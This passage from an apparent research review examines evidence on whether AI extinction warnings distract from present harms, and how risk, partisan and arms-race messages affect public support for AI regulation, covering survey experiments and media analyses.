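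Some of these outcomes would test distraction better than the printed ones. The question about other societal issues is directly relevant to the idea of a finite pool of worry. Respondents also had to rank the risks against one another by impact and, in Study 2, by likelihood. Support for policy matters because a person can stay just as worried about biased hiring software and still decide that the government should deal with superintelligence first. That is the kind of distraction that matters to lawmakers, and it would not appear in separate ratings of each harm's likelihood or severity.

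### What critics claim about institutions

Many critics are not talking about readers' private worries. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *Scientific American* essay was concerned with who shapes the rules. The editors of *Nature* compared the doomsday talk to "a magician's sleight of hand", in a passage that Price quotes to criticise it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the accusation most bluntly, arguing that AI executives divert attention from current harm by claiming that their products could one day wipe out civilisation, a trick that even the nuclear industry never tried. Several of these executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and none stopped work.

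Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, formalised the complaint that extinction talk distracts from the harms AI causes today. In their version, it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, helping companies turn public debate towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. These are factual claims about firms, newspapers or governments, so a survey of the public could not confirm or refute any of them.

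Swoboda and colleagues are not persuaded that extinction warnings drew investment to AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but they see no evidence that the talk caused the rise. They think ChatGPT's success explains both, since it attracted investors and made people more anxious about where the technology was heading. They add that even if warnings had brought in money, some of it could have gone towards fixing present problems. On the claim about executives, they point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the defence comes partly from an interested party.

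Companies can also make the distraction argument out of self-interest, to avoid rules on their most advanced models, just as they can use the extinction argument to appear responsible. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Since either argument can serve a company's interests, motives are poor evidence of whether extinction talk distracts from present harms. Newspaper coverage, legislative debate and funding are more useful evidence.

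### What newspapers print

If extinction talk had pushed present harms out of the news, it should take up a large share of coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm, and sort the harms into categories that human coders had developed from a sample.

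Of the 16,312 articles that described harm, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9 per cent covered legal and rights-related risks, and only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks. An article could fall into more than one category. Privacy and discrimination, two of the harms that critics most often describe as neglected, each appeared in about 13 per cent of articles, nearly twice the share for existential risks. Environmental damage appeared in 1.86 per cent, so it fits that description better than privacy or discrimination does.

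These figures are approximate. When the researchers checked the language model against the human coders, it had placed 14.6 per cent of the harms in a clearly wrong category. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so prominent subscription newspapers are underrepresented. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) partly fills this gap. It reports that three high-profile American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current impacts over speculative futures.

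*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, looked more closely at political slant in the United States. When covering the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets wrote about mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots and weak safeguards. If extinction talk crowded out present harms, the right-leaning outlets should have covered all of those harms less. They did cover socioeconomic and environmental harms less, in 25.7 per cent of articles against 36.7 per cent for left-leaning outlets. But they covered discrimination and toxic content more, in 36.1 per cent against 24.9 per cent, although the discrimination was often an alleged bias against conservatives. Political preferences seem to explain these choices better than competition for space does.

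Both analyses combine nearly three years of news, so a small share over the whole period does not rule out displacement. Researchers would need to count stories about bias month by month and check whether the number fell after the extinction statement of May 2023. A fall in their share of coverage would not be enough, because total coverage of AI was growing and the number of these stories could have risen even as their share fell.

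Industry influenced AI coverage before the extinction debate began. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes research on British news from 2018, when few outlets would have run a story about AI causing human extinction. Nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Companies evidently did not need talk of extinction to dominate the news about their products, though critics could fairly reply that such talk gave them a more flattering way to keep dominating it.

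Who leads the debate may also vary by country. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a close reading of Swedish commentary after ChatGPT appeared, concludes that academics lead the debate there more than politicians do. This is some evidence against the view that executives dominate the debate, though Sweden is small and has none of the largest AI laboratories.

### What legislators, researchers and funders attend to

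Extinction has gained a place on the political agenda. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that disputes one of the main arguments for existential risk, gives some examples. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened an international summit on the subject in 2023. The California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks, which the governor then vetoed. The Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million. A critic would see these examples as the diversion that Hanna and Bender feared, because officials who spent months on the summit or the bill could have worked on other things.

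The list doesn't show that money and time spent on a new concern would otherwise have gone to present harms. They may have come from donors and officials who would have done nothing about AI without it. A donor who gives to prevent extinction, for example, may never have considered funding research on hiring software. A fair test would need figures for both the new concern and present harms, such as spending on algorithmic discrimination before and after 2023.

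Records of parliamentary debate suggest that politicians still discuss present harms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analyses how members of 33 parliaments talk about AI and work. Job displacement and insecure incomes made up 53.1 per cent of what they said about threats, and workplace control another 19.5 per cent. The analysis covers only work, so it does not measure how much time the same members spent on extinction. It does suggest that one present harm can receive less policy attention than another. Copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media was the most common subject of members' calls for regulation or restriction, at 36.1 per cent. The category that included algorithmic management and human oversight came last, at 13.0 per cent, although workplace control was the second most common threat they raised.

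African governments have mostly focused on nearer-term dangers. According to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), when their policies and public statements mention AI safety at all, they overwhelmingly mean disinformation, data privacy, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Morocco has stressed risks from advanced AI more than other African countries have. The distraction argument is largely about debates in London, Washington and Silicon Valley, and evidence from those places may not apply elsewhere. Likewise, the Kenyan government's priorities are weak evidence of what British officials neglected while they prepared a summit.

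The published research is similarly mixed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work on AI safety, found that researchers have studied a broad range of concerns in developing and deploying AI systems. It also argues that recent discussion has narrowed to existential risk, so people now often think "AI safety" means only that. This is a more limited and more plausible version of the critics' complaint. Researchers may keep working on present harms while the public and politicians come to associate the whole field with extinction, which could make the other work harder to notice.

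### Replies and replications

Study 3 partly replicated Studies 1 and 2, but the same researchers ran all three within five months and recruited through the same website. An independent replication would be useful, especially in Britain, where only Study 2 took place. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still relies on Hoes and Gilardi for the effect on individuals. It concludes that their result counts against a simple distraction hypothesis about individuals, but that questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It also cites a contrasting argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

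Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, wrote publicly when the article came out that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the claim about individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from a claim about the coalitions that lobby governments, and said events had not supported the second claim either. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and argued that after it, safety campaigners and ethics campaigners had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts while mostly refusing to work together.

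One executive order, which Trump has since rescinded, is limited evidence for a general conclusion. But it reveals a weakness in the institutional version of the argument, which depends on the assumption that officials' attention is fixed. A government that sets up an office to examine dangerous models has also hired people who can examine biased ones. No one has yet shown that talk about extinction influences whether the government asks them to do so.

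## Experiments on risk messages, support for regulation and party division

Hoes and Gilardi's printed results do not show whether an alarming message changes what people want done about AI. Researchers who have published effects on policy views mostly warned people about more immediate dangers than extinction, such as deceptive election campaigns and job losses.

### From worry to policy

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning advanced systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These correlations don't show whether frightening people would increase their support. Someone who dislikes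 large technology companies might rate AI as dangerous and favour a ban whatever she has read about it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) reports a June 2024 experiment that randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to four groups of almost 500. One group read examples of campaigns using AI to deceive voters, a category that includes fake recordings of candidates and bots posing as ordinary citizens. Two other groups read about campaigns using AI for office work or for reaching voters, and the control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether governments should immediately halt and temporarily ban the development and use of powerful AI.

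Thirty-eight per cent of people who had read about deception agreed, compared with 29 per cent of the control group. The 95 per cent interval for the 9-point difference is about 3 to 15 points. People who had read about deception also wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections, were more likely to put safety ahead of innovation, and felt less in control of their own lives. They didn't think elections were any less fair.

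A voter who objects to fake recordings could ask for a law against only those. Jungherr and his co-authors think people treat election campaigns as typical examples of AI and judge the whole technology by them, and they worry that this will lead to needlessly sweeping bans. But respondents rated each policy separately, and their answers had no consequences for them. Some of the 38 per cent may have used the question to express disgust, and might have settled for the narrower law if they had been asked to choose.

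The result is also relevant to the distraction hypothesis, because a message about a present harm increased support for a halt, which people worried about extinction have campaigned for since 2023. Concern about one AI danger seems to spread to others at least sometimes, as it did in Hoes and Gilardi's first study.

Warnings about job losses and environmental damage can have similar effects. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In an online experiment on AI's environmental impact, negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, while positive messages did the reverse.

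No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to an extinction-risk appeal and then reported their support for a pause, a treaty or a licensing scheme. The closest data are probably the answers on AI governance that appear in Hoes and Gilardi's public files but not in their paper. Until somebody analyses them, the belief that extinction warnings win support for such policies rests on experiments about other harms and on correlations like Bullock's.

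### Alarming articles and human-like wording

Some critics think the public fears AI partly because writers describe software as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, which is software that suggests films and products. Half of these texts used human-like wording and half avoided it. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

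Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether humans might become unable to switch off advanced AI. The wording made little or no difference to their answers. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can support the claim that a message had no effect. With both technologies combined, the data on fear of losing control fitted "no effect" better. For language models alone, the data were inconclusive.

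Another 97 people read unedited extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Hou and colleagues included this "Doomsday" packet to check that a single session could change anyone's mind. As a reason to expect that it could, they cited an earlier experiment in which Palm and colleagues (2025) gave Americans articles about AI's benefits or its risks.

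Readers of the alarming packet came to see AI's effect on society much less favourably. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, a result about 37 times as likely if the packet had an effect as if it had none. Surprisingly, it was unclear whether they became more afraid of losing control. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after the reading to avoid repetition, which may have hidden a change. For this packet, they also compared people only with their own earlier answers, without subtracting the change among people who read the neutral packets.

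They didn't ask about policy, but the fall in confidence matters for it. A licensing scheme depends on tests that distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. If an alarming article convinces people that such tests don't work, they may prefer a ban or decide that nothing can be done. Witte's theory of fear appeals predicts the second response when people see no workable remedy.

### Can a short reading move experts?

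Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put a small reading experiment inside a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. He assigned each participant at random to one of four passages:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, explaining why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals;
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning mainly about other technologies;
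- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario set in the near future;
- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither extinction nor human-level AI and served as the comparison.

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and the claim that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. After reading, they agreed slightly less that the risks were overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Field found no statistically significant effect, and the passages produced similar reactions despite their very different tones.

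He suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews and may defend them against challenge. That could be true, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. The standard deviation of their answers to a typical statement was about 1.2 points, so a comparison of ratings after reading two different passages would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. An effect as large as the average fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis would be about 0.35 points. Subtracting each person's earlier rating would reduce the margin of error, but probably not enough to detect an effect of that size.

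The sample may also have included few people whom a warning could persuade. Only about a tenth of the experts Field emailed took part, and he notes that those already interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. Before reading anything, 77 per cent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some participants objected to the form of the warning. One wrote that the passage offered "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and several complained that its writer had extrapolated from a trend. Such readers might respond better to a technical paper than to a story, but Field didn't test this.

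### Reading a party difference

Republicans and Democrats in the United States are similarly worried about AI but disagree more about what to do about it. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that AI's growing use in daily life left them more concerned than excited, but they differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern among local policymakers, whose parties agreed more about AI's likely effects than about policy.

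People who trust the government are more likely to favour regulation, so a warning that alarms both parties equally could still divide them over it. The added worry might lead those who trust the government to support a new agency and leave those who don't feeling resigned. Researchers who ask only about worry would miss this difference.

Surveys conflict on how partisan AI already is. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) describes AI as "not a polarized issue". Dror Walter, who led a study for the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks AI has not been politicized in the United States, "at least not yet". But according to Dolan's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026), Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about AI's economic effects followed party lines. Some of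 the conflict probably comes from differences in the questions, because asking who will lose a job to AI brings up old disputes about unions and markets that a general question about AI does not.

None of these surveys shows how a message affects the parties. That requires comparing how much each party's support changed, which is easy to confuse with each party's final level of support. The table's starting figures are the shares of Republicans and Democrats who supported an immediate halt to AI in the control group of another experiment by Jungherr and colleagues. The figures after the message are invented.

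| What the message does | Republicans | Democrats | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves both equally | 39% to 45% | 28% to 34% | 11 points, unchanged |
| Polarizes | 39% to 47% | 28% to 30% | 11 to 17 points |
| Brings them closer | 39% to 39% | 28% to 36% | 11 to 3 points |

In the top row, Republicans are still 11 points more favourable than Democrats after reading the message, but the parties were just as far apart without it, so the gap isn't evidence that the message is divisive. The bottom row shows that an effect in only one party can narrow the gap, even though it may look divisive. When a party already supports a policy almost unanimously, its support has little room to rise, so the parties can appear to converge even when their views have changed in much the same way.

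In that experiment, also run in June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some read about Republican candidates using AI deceptively, others read about Democratic candidates doing the same, and the control group read nothing. Democrats who read about either party's deceptive use became significantly more likely to support halting AI. Jungherr and colleagues mention no such rise among Republicans. If Republicans' support did not change, the message brought the parties closer, as in the bottom row.

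This is the best available evidence on whether an AI risk message polarizes people, but it is weak. With about 500 people per party in each condition, an estimate of the change in the party gap would have a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The researchers also did not try to recruit representative partisans, so the 11-point gap may not hold nationally. Still, Republicans were more favourable to a halt, which is striking because Republican local officials were consistently less supportive of regulation. Perhaps some people who distrust regulators would rather stop a technology than have officials supervise it.

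Outside experiments, the surveys of local officials also found that support for regulating AI rose between 2022 and 2023. The partisan gap seemed to shrink as a majority of Republicans came to favour regulation. ChatGPT was released during that period, but the surveys had no control group, so they can't show that it caused the change.

### Party leaders and messengers

Voters often form opinions on unfamiliar policies from their party's position, which political scientists call a party cue. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were the most favourable to moderating AI output. It attributes the pattern partly to what the parties' leaders say. The leaders may equally be repeating what their supporters already believed, and a survey taken at one time can't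 distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment could test how party leaders' positions affect support for an AI slowdown by giving everyone the same proposal and telling some of them that Trump opposes it, others that leading Democrats support it, and the rest nothing about either. No published experiment seems to have done this for AI. Jungherr and colleagues named parties only as wrongdoers. Republicans read that Republican candidates had used AI to deceive, but not what Republican leaders wanted done about it. Partisans condemned the practice more after reading about their own side's conduct, but equivalence tests showed that any change in how favourably people saw the parties was too small to matter.

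The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, has varied a candidate's stance on AI. This shows whether voters reward a candidate for a position, but not whether a party leader could change his supporters' minds about a pause. A cue experiment would address that by testing whether people adopt a position because of who holds it.

Researchers have done slightly more work on messengers outside politics. In the environmental experiment, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Field's participants received Russell's passage most favourably, but the passages also differed in content, so their reaction may have had nothing to do with Russell's reputation. Comparing scientists with journalists is also a weak test of the messenger's importance, because Americans now hear warnings about AI from executives who sell it. A reader might think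 an executive unusually well informed or suspect him of advertising.

### Competing messages and fading effects

People in these experiments usually read one side of the argument, but elsewhere they hear both, such as a scientist's warning and a company's promise of new medicines. Suppose an article about risks raises support for a ban by 9 points and an article about benefits lowers it by 6. If the effects simply add, support rises by 3 points among people who read both. Comparing people who read only the risk article with people who read only the benefit article would give a 15-point difference, which is larger than the effect of either article.

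Experiments often compare a positive message about AI with a warning. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports an experiment in Germany in which 862 people read a news-style article about AI that stressed either progress or risk. Those who read about progress trusted AI more. The progress article may have raised trust, the risk article may have lowered it, or both, so the difference doesn't show how much a warning alone would change trust.

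People who hear opposing messages about AI have to decide which is stronger, and may fall back on their party or their existing opinion of technology. So two messages that each move the parties equally could divide them when people hear both, and experiments that show each person only one message would not detect this. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested competing written frames, alongside pictures, in a nationally representative survey about developing, funding and banning AI. They ran the experiment before ChatGPT was released, when most people had heard far less from either side.

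Majority support for regulation can persist after people hear arguments against it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI that the survey described. Because this was not a randomized comparison, it cannot show how much the argument reduced support.

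Effects also shrink with time. In 2016 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used the last digit of his readers' birth dates to assign them either one of four essays on the dangers of AI or an unrelated essay about whether we live in a simulation. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. After a month about two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of every risk essay were still more concerned than readers of the unrelated one. The four risk essays had about the same effect.

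These participants were unusual because only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate and many admired the author, so some may have raised their answers out of politeness. Of the 3,627 people who answered the first survey, 2,347 answered the second, and those who dropped out may have been the least persuaded. Alexander asked only about belief and concern, so the experiment doesn't show how long a change in policy views would last.

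*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that effects faded faster in a much larger project on political attitudes. A month after people talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. Conversations had initially moved people about 40 to 50 per cent further than a 200-word message from the same model, so an experiment that uses a short text may understate the immediate effect of a conversation.

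Effects fade because people forget the details and other news replaces them. Any wish to please the researcher should also have worn off after a month. Nobody has measured how long an AI warning changes support for a policy. If 40 per cent of the 9-point rise in support for a halt survived, a little under 4 points would remain. With 500 people per group, Jungherr and colleagues would usually have missed a difference that small. They would have needed about 2,100 per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point difference, and more at the start to allow for people who drop out.

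## Experiments on arms race and rivalry messages

Researchers have tested race framings much less often than warnings about AI's harms, and most of the race experiments concern weapons. Politicians now use the framing mainly to argue that China will win if Washington burdens American developers with rules. The best-known experiment, run in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, asked people about military spending.

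### Three messages about an arms race

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov conducted between 6 and 14 June 2018. They preregistered their analysis and weighted the answers to match the adult population.

For the arms race experiment, every participant first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. The sentence added that the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control. The 510 people in the control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three further passages:

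- The nationalist passage (505 people) described military and technology leaders who wanted the government to invest much more in AI and stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.
- The danger passage (493 people) warned that both countries might rush out military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that this could cause a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
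- The common humanity passage (492 people) gave the same warning but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and also that researchers could "create AI for the good of the world".

Participants then rated two statements, shown in random order, from "strongly agree" (scored 2) to "strongly disagree" (scored −2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

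The table shows the results. The average scores are calculated from the published percentages, using Zhang and Dafoe's rule of giving everyone who answered "don't know" the overall average.

| Passage | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Invest: average score | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree | Cooperate: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 49% | 16% | 0.55 |
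| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 46% | 19% | 0.46 |
| Danger | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 50% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 51% | 15% | 0.60 |

Only the danger passage had a clear effect, and only on military investment. Support for cooperation did not change significantly in any group.

### What the reported 27 per cent measures

Zhang and Dafoe write that the danger passage reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. That figure is the relative difference between the average scores, which were about 0.613 in the control group and 0.446 among people who read the danger passage. The share who agreed was only 3 percentage points lower among those readers, and the share who disagreed was 6 points higher.

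That percentage depends on which answer is scored as zero. Zhang and Dafoe scored a neutral answer as 0, so the control group's average was small and any change looked large beside it. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, which is less than 5 per cent. The drop in points is more informative: support fell by 0.17 on a scale that spans four points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. That is about half the average effect of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals overall, but close to the 0.14 they found in samples of the general population. In their summary, Zhang and Dafoe say more modestly that the message "slightly decreases" support.

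Even this effect is uncertain. The published percentages give a 95 per cent interval for the fall of roughly 0.03 to 0.30 points and a p-value of about 0.02, before allowing for the survey weights, which would make the estimate a little less precise. The experiment compared three passages with the control group on two statements, making six tests. In other parts of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Here that would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and the effect of the danger passage would not be statistically significant.

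The common humanity passage gives another reason for caution, because it contained the same paragraph about uncontrollable weapons and nuclear escalation but did not change support for military investment. If that paragraph were enough to change people's minds, both passages should have worked. Musk's talk of a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the alarm. Respondents may also have trusted the two men differently, or the gap may be due to chance. Research on fear appeals suggests that the more hopeful passage should do better, but Hawking's hope was for AI in general and gave no reason to think that either policy would work.

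Hawking's words are also close to an extinction-risk appeal, and the policies in the experiment included common safety standards with China. The experiment is therefore a rare test of how talk of catastrophe affects support for an international agreement. The common humanity passage raised the average cooperation score by about 0.04 points, with an interval from about −0.10 to 0.18. This rules out a large gain but is consistent with a small one or none.

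People who read the nationalist passage supported military investment slightly less than the control group did. The interval runs from a fall of about 0.21 points to a rise of about 0.06, so the passage gained little or no support for military AI. Because the interval includes zero, the result does not show that the passage backfired.

The experiment is too small to show whether talk of an arms race polarizes people by party. The survey included 470 Republicans and 699 Democrats, or roughly 118 and 175 for each version of the message. An estimate of the change in the gap between the parties would have a margin of error of about 0.36 points, more than twice the effect of the danger passage.

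### A control group that had already read about the race

Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that an arms race was beginning. The statement about investment also told them that the United States might "fall behind" China. The table therefore shows only the effect of adding an argument for or against racing to that framing. The experiment did not measure how people would have answered without any mention of China.

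The opening sentence may already have raised support for military investment in all four groups, leaving little room for the nationalist passage to raise it further. The result for that passage therefore does not show that race framings have no effect on public opinion. A control group that read about AI without any mention of China would have shown whether the opening sentence had this effect.

A memo saying that China was catching up would probably have contained little that was new to many participants. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely various problems were to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, and the average answer for a US–China arms race was 60 per cent. They also assigned each participant to rate either American or Chinese AI research. Of those asked about the United States, 46 per cent rated its research above average or the best in the world,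 and 53 per cent of those asked about China said the same of Chinese research.

The opening sentence also made the subject military by listing weapons, propaganda and spying but no commercial products. Someone who wants the army to have better AI may still want strict rules for a company that sells chatbots, so the answers reveal little about views on licensing or testing requirements.

### Investing and cooperating at the same time

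Participants did not treat racing and cooperating as alternatives, though commentators usually present them that way. Support for more military AI was almost unrelated to support for cooperating with China. The correlation was −0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other to the same degree.

A person can hold both views without contradiction. During the Cold War, for example, the United States built nuclear weapons and negotiated limits on them. But Zhang and Dafoe included a downside in each statement, so agreeing with both meant accepting a worse arms race and also giving up advantages to avoid one. Some participants may have weighed these downsides and accepted both. Others may have agreed with each statement simply because it sounded reasonable.

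Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone communicating the dangers of an arms race must explain the trade-off, noting that people who read the danger passage were more likely to treat the two policies as incompatible. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* gives the correlation between support for the two policies in each group: −0.12 after the danger passage, −0.06 in the control group, −0.03 after the nationalist passage and −0.01 after the common humanity passage. With about 500 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the difference between −0.12 and −0.06 could easily be due to chance.

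These correlations are the closest the experiment comes to measuring deliberation. If a race message crowded out thought about trade-offs, people who read it might see less tension between the policies. The correlation of −0.03 for the nationalist passage faintly suggests this, but that difference is even smaller. The messages also had no detectable effect on the share of people who answered "don't know", which was between 12 and 14 per cent in every group for the statement on investment.

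Trade-off questions require respondents to make the choice that this design left open. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* is a 2026 example, but a poll that asks everyone the same question can't show how a race message affects the answers.

### Horowitz, Carpenter and "killer robots"

Another line of research concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty to ban them, citing the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war that refers states to the "dictates of the public conscience" on matters that treaties don't cover. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans to see whether the public objected to these weapons, and found that a majority did, including a majority of military personnel.

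Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania then tested how firm this opposition was. In an experiment published in 2016, he asked some Americans about autonomous weapons without any context and gave others a reason to want them. Without context, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support was higher when people read that other countries were developing such weapons or that the weapons would protect American troops. He concluded that public opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons offended the public conscience.

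This seems to contradict the 2018 result, in which the nationalist passage produced no gain. The difference in design may explain it. Horowitz compared people who had read about foreign rivals with people who had not, while Zhang and Dafoe compared two groups that both had. If the first mention of a rival has most of the effect, both findings could be right. But the studies also differed in their samples and questions. Horowitz used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) and asked about one controversial kind of weapon.

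Carpenter objected on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Her strongest criticism was that every scenario Horowitz had added favoured the weapons. Respondents read about soldiers' lives and military effectiveness but not about robots killing civilians, malfunctioning or making war more likely, although people in her own survey had raised these worries unprompted. She wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to complain if she had frightened respondents with weapons that turned on their users.

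She also thought the experiment measured the wrong thing. A conscience is supposed to hold when there are practical reasons to ignore it, so the public may have a moral objection even if some people yield to those reasons. She noted that half of Horowitz's respondents still opposed the weapons after reading arguments in their favour. She preferred to ask a plain question and have people explain their answers in their own words. In her 2013 survey, supporters of the weapons mostly wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

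Horowitz replied on the same blog a week later. He said he had tested whether political arguments could change opinion, and had not tried to measure the public conscience. Voters, he said, encounter foreign policy questions through such arguments and seldom without them. He also denied that his scenarios were uniformly favourable, since he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others. He admitted that no scenario made them definitively worse. He had left this out because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, so the informative test was whether good news about them would reduce the opposition. He expected bad news to increase it, and thought that somebody should check.

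Carpenter replied in the comments that she objected only to what Horowitz had inferred about the Martens Clause, not to survey experiments themselves. The two largely agreed on whether messages change opinion. Her objection still matters for research on race framings. An experiment whose messages all point one way can show that opinion will move in that direction, but not where it would settle after a public debate in which one side mentioned the rival's weapons and the other mentioned dead civilians. The 2018 arms race experiment included passages that pointed in opposite directions, but no participant read more than one of them.

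### Does it matter who the rival is?

Later studies of autonomous weapons give less support to the idea that naming an enemy changes people's opinions. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and colleagues varied the enemy's identity in an experiment in four countries and found no significant effect.

The four-country result does not directly contradict Horowitz. Reading that rivals are developing a weapon gives people a reason to want it too, while learning which country the army is fighting gives them a reason to dislike the enemy. A race framing about China usually gives them both reasons. The four-country result suggests that naming China may add little to the claim that a rival is catching up. But a non-significant result is compatible with a small effect, and views on using a weapon in battle may not carry over to views on a technological race.

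The most recent large study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), is a survey rather than an experiment. In January 2026, 9,000 people rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The sample included 1,000 people each from China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

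People in all nine countries rated the fully autonomous system lowest. Support was also consistently lower for uses that involved killing, and fell as machines took over more of the decision. Carpenter's finding that the public dislikes autonomous weapons therefore still holds, even though wars in Ukraine and elsewhere have made military AI familiar. The dislike did not extend to military AI in general. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less favourable to the fully autonomous system, but their objection was much less closely related to their views of the other uses.

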